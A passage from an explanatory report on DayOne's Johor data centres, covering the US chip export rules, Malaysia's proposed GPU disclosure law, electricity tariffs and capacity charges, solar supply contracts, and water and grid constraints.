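Speedmatrix was also a DayOne tenant, renting 18 MW. DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending the contracts, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026). The formal termination is due within 90 days. Bridge Data Centres, another operator in the region, had already removed Megaspeed as a tenant.

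DayOne's customers were paying for more than 1 GW in October, so the 18 MW loss is less than 2% of the total. But at Epoch AI's densities for Nusajaya, 18 MW could support between 12,000 and 23,000 H100-equivalents, at least 16 times the threshold in the US rule. Nobody has published what Speedmatrix installed there.

DayOne had several reasons to act, and the reports do not show how much each one mattered. The Entity List addition, the new BIS rule and MITI's instruction all came within about ten days. DayOne depends on loans to build, and it called the banks so quickly that financing seems to have been a major reason. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed M'sia unit after US chip curbs* (2026) adds that, according to its sources, DayOne needed to cut ties with Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider the company.

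DayOne has also paused its US share listing. In late October, before the November revelations about Megaspeed and the release of the BIS chip rule, the company was reportedly already considering a smaller offering or a delay. Those events may have made investors more cautious, but they cannot explain DayOne's earlier hesitation.

### The proposed monitoring law

Malaysia is considering its own law on data centre operations and the use of high-performance chips, which Johari outlined on 12 November. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and how many GPUs they will import. He said Malaysia needed to ensure that companies importing chips under US restrictions meant to use them in the country rather than re-export them.

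Such a register would give Malaysia the import records it lacks. If an operator had declared 10,000 GPUs and inspectors found 8,000, the government would at least know to ask about the other 2,000.

Electricity use could help check the declarations. A hall that supposedly contains thousands of working GPUs but draws almost no power should be inspected. But power readings alone cannot identify chips. Storage servers can use as many megawatts as AI servers, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that a megawatt of newer chips provides nearly twice the computing power of a megawatt of older ones. Small losses would also be hard to detect. Removing 760 H100s from Nusajaya might reduce the campus's load by about 1.1 MW out of 473, or roughly 0.2%, which normal changes in use could easily hide. Inspectors would also need serial numbers or access to the servers.

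The disclosures Johari described cover a data centre's operator, location and GPUs, but not the customers who log in from abroad. The law could therefore help Malaysia detect smuggling, but Malaysia would still not know whether a neocloud in Johor was serving Alibaba. To control remote access, it would also have to require information about tenants' customers.

DayOne would have to obtain the GPU numbers from its tenants, possibly by adding disclosure terms to its leases. It is not clear whether the law would apply to existing campuses or only to new applications. The government was still considering the proposal in mid-November and does not appear to have published a bill.

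### The disagreement over remote access

The US government argues that a ban on shipping chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can train the same models on the same chips in Johor. BIS says that computing power on this scale could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is also putting pressure on governments by warning in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the US export control system.

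Malaysia has accepted much of this in practice but objects to accusations made without proof. "We cannot simply accuse," Johari said, asking for the shipping documents behind any alleged re-export. This is a fair demand in a smuggling case, where Malaysian authorities would have to prove that chips left the country. It does not address the American concern about remote access, where the chips stay in Malaysia and there may be no shipping documents.

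The industry is mainly worried about losing customers. 박 reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg the US rule would reduce demand for AI computing in both existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Malaysia could suffer most. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that investors and lenders are reassessing the risks. Johari is more optimistic, saying the US rules will give investors "clear direction".

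The fear of lost demand is reasonable, but how much demand falls will depend on how BIS handles licences and the recommender exception. If BIS interprets the exception broadly, ByteDance may be able to keep using many of its existing chips. If BIS interprets it narrowly and refuses most licences, Chinese companies will have much less reason to rent AI capacity in Johor, and DayOne would need other customers for the buildings it has not yet leased.

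## Electricity, water and planning conditions

Unlike the chip rules, the rules on electricity and water apply to DayOne directly, because it buys the power and applies for permission to build.

### The 2025 electricity tariff

Peninsular Malaysia introduced a new electricity tariff on 1 July 2025. It groups customers by supply voltage, and the Energy Commission has set it to run until December 2027. SoyaCincau (2025) reported that the average base rate rose from 39.95 to 45.40 sen (hundredths of a ringgit) per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

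Bills now show four separate charges, which TNB lists as energy, capacity, network and retail. The energy charge covers the electricity a customer consumes. The capacity charge pays for keeping enough power stations available, the network charge for lines and substations, and the retail charge for metering and billing. A monthly fuel adjustment raises or lowers the generation part of the bill as fuel prices and payments to power producers change. A data centre's electricity costs can therefore change between tariff reviews.

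The Commission said the average overall cost of electricity would fall by up to 19%, even though the base rate went up. The total could fall because the old system added a separate adjustment for fuel costs on top of the base rate. However, analysts who attended a TNB briefing said data centres would enter an "ultra-high voltage" category averaging about 60 sen per kWh and would pay 10% to 15% more (Tang, 2025, *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say*). Public Investment Bank put the extra cost for a 100 MW facility at up to RM63 million a year.

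These estimates are consistent with each other. A constant load of 100 MW uses 876 million kWh a year, so an extra RM63 million a year works out at about 7.2 sen per kWh. At 60 sen per kWh, the annual bill would be about RM526 million, which is 13.6% more than the roughly RM463 million it would be without the increase.

DayOne's Nusajaya campus is several times larger. Epoch AI estimates its servers' power at 473 MW, not counting cooling and other equipment. DayOne reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.33 for 2025, meaning that its sites draw 1.33 MW for every megawatt that reaches the servers. At that ratio, Nusajaya would draw about 629 MW at full load, and an extra 7.2 sen per kWh would cost nearly RM400 million a year. The actual cost is probably well below this, since few data centres run every server at full load all year.

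Tenants generally pay most of the increase through their power charges, but DayOne pays for power in halls without a tenant. It could also lose some future business if higher power prices make Johor less attractive than other places.

### How much power data centres use

Official figures for data centre demand range from about 1 GW to more than 12 GW, depending on whether they cover current, contracted or planned use.

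Consumption is the smallest of these figures, but it is growing fast. In December 2024, 19 data centres used 434.5 MW, about 2.2% of the peninsula's total, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). By August 2026, data centres were using 1,374 MW, or 58.5% of the 2,346 MW they had contracted for, according to The Star's *Data centres using just 58.5% of contracted power, says Fadillah* (2026).

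Data centre projects had approval for 12.3 GW of electricity supply by August 2026, and the government expects the sector's maximum demand to reach 8.39 GW by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026).

A still larger figure for maximum demand, 23,500 MW for 117 data centres in Malaysia, appeared in November 2026. The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other* (2026) makes clear that these are approved projects, worth RM385.7 billion in total, though accounts differed on whether they were already operating. Bernama's *Malaysia's Data Centre Boom Tests Net-Zero Ambitions* cites a separate count by the research platform Baxtel of 125 operational data centres.

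The 23,500 MW figure cannot be present use. TNB's record peak for all its customers together, set in April 2026, was 21,500 MW, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia's utility demand*. The figure is also nearly twice the supply approved by August. Its basis is unclear, but it may be what all the projects would draw if built to full size.

| Figure | What it measures |
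|---|---|
| 1,374 MW | Data centres' actual use, August 2026 |
| 2,346 MW | Demand they had contracted for, August 2026 |
| 8,390 MW | Government projection of maximum demand by 2030 |
| 12,300 MW | Supply approved for data centre projects by August 2026 |
| 23,500 MW | Maximum demand reported for the 117 approved projects |

### Paying for unused capacity

TNB has to plan power stations, lines and substations for the demand that customers declare. If actual use falls short of that demand, the equipment earns too little to cover its cost, and other developers may have to wait for power that nobody is using. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia's power system* reports that some operators make only short commitments, which makes the investment harder to recover.

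Some of the gap is normal, because tenants take time to fill a new hall with servers. But the Energy Commission also found signs of speculative applications when it compared developers' requests with their customers' commitments and actual consumption. Deputy trade minister Liew Chin Tong said in November 2025 that the government wanted data centres to use 85% of the maximum demand they had declared (Choy, 2025, *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity*). Data centres would have needed to use about 620 MW more to reach 85% of what they had contracted by August 2026.

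In October 2026 trade minister Johari told Parliament that operators would have to pay for power capacity they commit to but do not use (The Star, *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari*, 2026). A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption to catch AI* described the charge as still a plan, alongside the proposed law on chip disclosures. The government does not appear to have announced a rate or said how much unused capacity it would tolerate.

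The threshold for the charge would greatly affect what an operator pays. Suppose a campus has contracted for 200 MW and draws 117 MW, a share close to the national average. The operator would pay for 83 MW if the charge applied to all unused capacity, but for 53 MW if it applied only to the shortfall below the 85% target.

DayOne is partly protected because customers have booked about as much capacity as it has in service or under construction. It is therefore not building many halls without customers, though tenants may fill the halls slowly. Its take-or-pay contracts protect its rent, but the wording of each lease would determine whether it could also pass on a new government charge. The charge would be harder to pass on for power that DayOne reserves before it has signed a tenant. DayOne describes itself in its publicity as "building ahead of demand", and the charge would make that strategy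 more expensive.

### CRESS and DayOne's solar contracts

The Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme (CRESS), launched in September 2024, lets companies contract for electricity from renewable generators. An article on TNB's website argues that the new tariff makes the scheme more attractive to large users, but an industry source in W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia brace for higher electricity bills* expected data centres' operating costs to rise despite CRESS.

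A CRESS purchase works roughly as follows:

1. A company signs a supply contract with a renewable energy developer.
2. The developer's solar farm or other plant sends its electricity into the public grid.
3. The company's data centre goes on taking electricity from the same grid.
4. If the contract includes renewable energy certificates, the company receives them and can count the plant's output towards its own renewable supply.

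DayOne signed its first CRESS agreement with TNB in June 2025, for up to 500 MW over 21 years. In June 2026 it announced further contracts with two TNB subsidiaries, TNB Renewables and TNB Power Generation. These cover about 1.5 gigawatts-peak of solar panels, on land and floating on hydroelectric reservoirs, and 2.2 gigawatt-hours of batteries. DayOne will also receive the renewable energy certificates. It aims to use 100% renewable energy across the company by 2030, or earlier if market conditions allow.

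The 1.5 gigawatts-peak (GWp) in these contracts is what the panels would produce in strong, direct sunlight. Averaged over day and night, solar panels in Malaysia produce perhaps a sixth of their peak output, so these would supply about 250 MW, or about two-fifths of what Nusajaya alone would draw at full load. The batteries could move some of the midday output into the evening, but 2.2 GWh would run the whole campus at full load for only about three and a half hours.

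For the rest of the night, and on cloudy days, DayOne's servers would depend on other power stations. *Malaysia's gas-guzzling data centre boom clashes with its clean energy goals* (Daniele, 2026) reports that this power increasingly comes from gas. A company can therefore buy enough certificates to match its annual consumption and still use gas power every night. The contracts still help by giving developers a reliable buyer for new solar plants, but they do not make the campus independent of the grid.

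In 2025, DayOne bought about 180 GWh of renewable electricity through green tariffs. That is enough to supply a constant load of about 20 MW, a small fraction of the 390 MW it had in service in Johor by the end of January 2026.

### Approvals in Johor

Johor set up a committee in 2024 to vet data centre projects. By late that year it had rejected about 30% of applications because developers had not shown they would use water and energy sustainably, according to DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, a Reuters story from 2025. Lee Ting Han, the vice chair of the state's data centre coordination body, said the approval rate had since risen as applicants became more familiar with the process.

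The approval rate may have risen because developers improved their designs, or only because they learned how to present them. The committee did not stop the boom, and by mid-2025 Johor had approved 42 projects worth RM164.45 billion.

The committee vets applications, so it has the most influence before a developer builds. DayOne's Nusajaya campus was already operating before the committee existed, but later phases or new sites could still need its approval. Reuters named no applicants in its report on the rejections, so the report does not show whether the committee has ever changed a DayOne project.

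Malaysia has since tightened its requirements for new data centres. Operators must show that they have access to their own power and water supplies before they connect to the grid, according to the research firm BMI, cited in Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). This could make a large difference to DayOne's next campus, depending on what counts as a company's own power. An on-site gas plant clearly would count, but DayOne's solar contracts might not, because their electricity arrives through the grid that the new campus has yet to join.

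### Saving water can cost electricity

Data centres need cooling because nearly all the electricity their servers use turns into heat. Evaporating water removes that heat with relatively little power. Cooling systems that use less water generally need more electricity for chillers and fans. A DayOne representative described this trade-off in a Chinese-language press report that TNB (2025) reproduced, and said the company was looking for efficient technology to balance water and electricity use.

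PUE measures only electricity, so a data centre can improve its score by evaporating more water. Efficiency rules that limit only PUE could therefore encourage water use, while rules that limit only water use could increase the load on the grid.

If a campus with 100 MW of servers switched to a cooling system that saved water but raised its PUE from 1.33 to 1.43, it would draw another 10 MW. At 60 sen per kWh, the extra electricity would cost about RM53 million a year. DayOne's tenants would pay this if the company passed it on with the rest of the electricity bill.

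Malaysia's data centres were using only about half of their approved water and electricity in 2026, according to Choy (2026), in *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*. Their water use could therefore roughly double without new approvals. The water figure is national, so it cannot be used to determine whether a particular district in Johor has enough.

### Whether the grid can keep up

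The main objection to the boom is that data centres will leave less electricity for everyone else or make it more expensive. BMI expects new data centres in Johor to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, equal to a constant load of 3.4 GW. That would be 18% of the peninsula's electricity supply, up from 6% in 2026, and the growth would use more than 90% of the expected net increase in generation.

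BMI considers grid connections a bigger problem than power stations. TNB plans to spend RM43 billion on upgrades, but major projects usually take five to ten years. DayOne can build a data centre within a year, so a finished building could go years without a connection unless the developer secured one early.

*Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by the regional economic research organisation AMRO, finds that data centres have helped growth and employment, but that their drawbacks include limited domestic value added and strain on natural resources.

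*Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that the government says power supply will be sufficient for the next two years despite the surge in demand. But officials also say the country must fill a 9 GW gap in gas-fired capacity by 2032, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

Malaysia plans to open a separate wholesale electricity market for data centres and other very large users by 2029 or 2030 (Zulkifli, *Malaysia bakal rangka pasaran elektrik khas pusat data menjelang 2029*, 2026). The aim is to safeguard supply for households and factories (The Straits Times, *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, 2026). If the government requires existing data centres to join, DayOne's tenants could face market prices instead of the regulated tariff partway through their leases.
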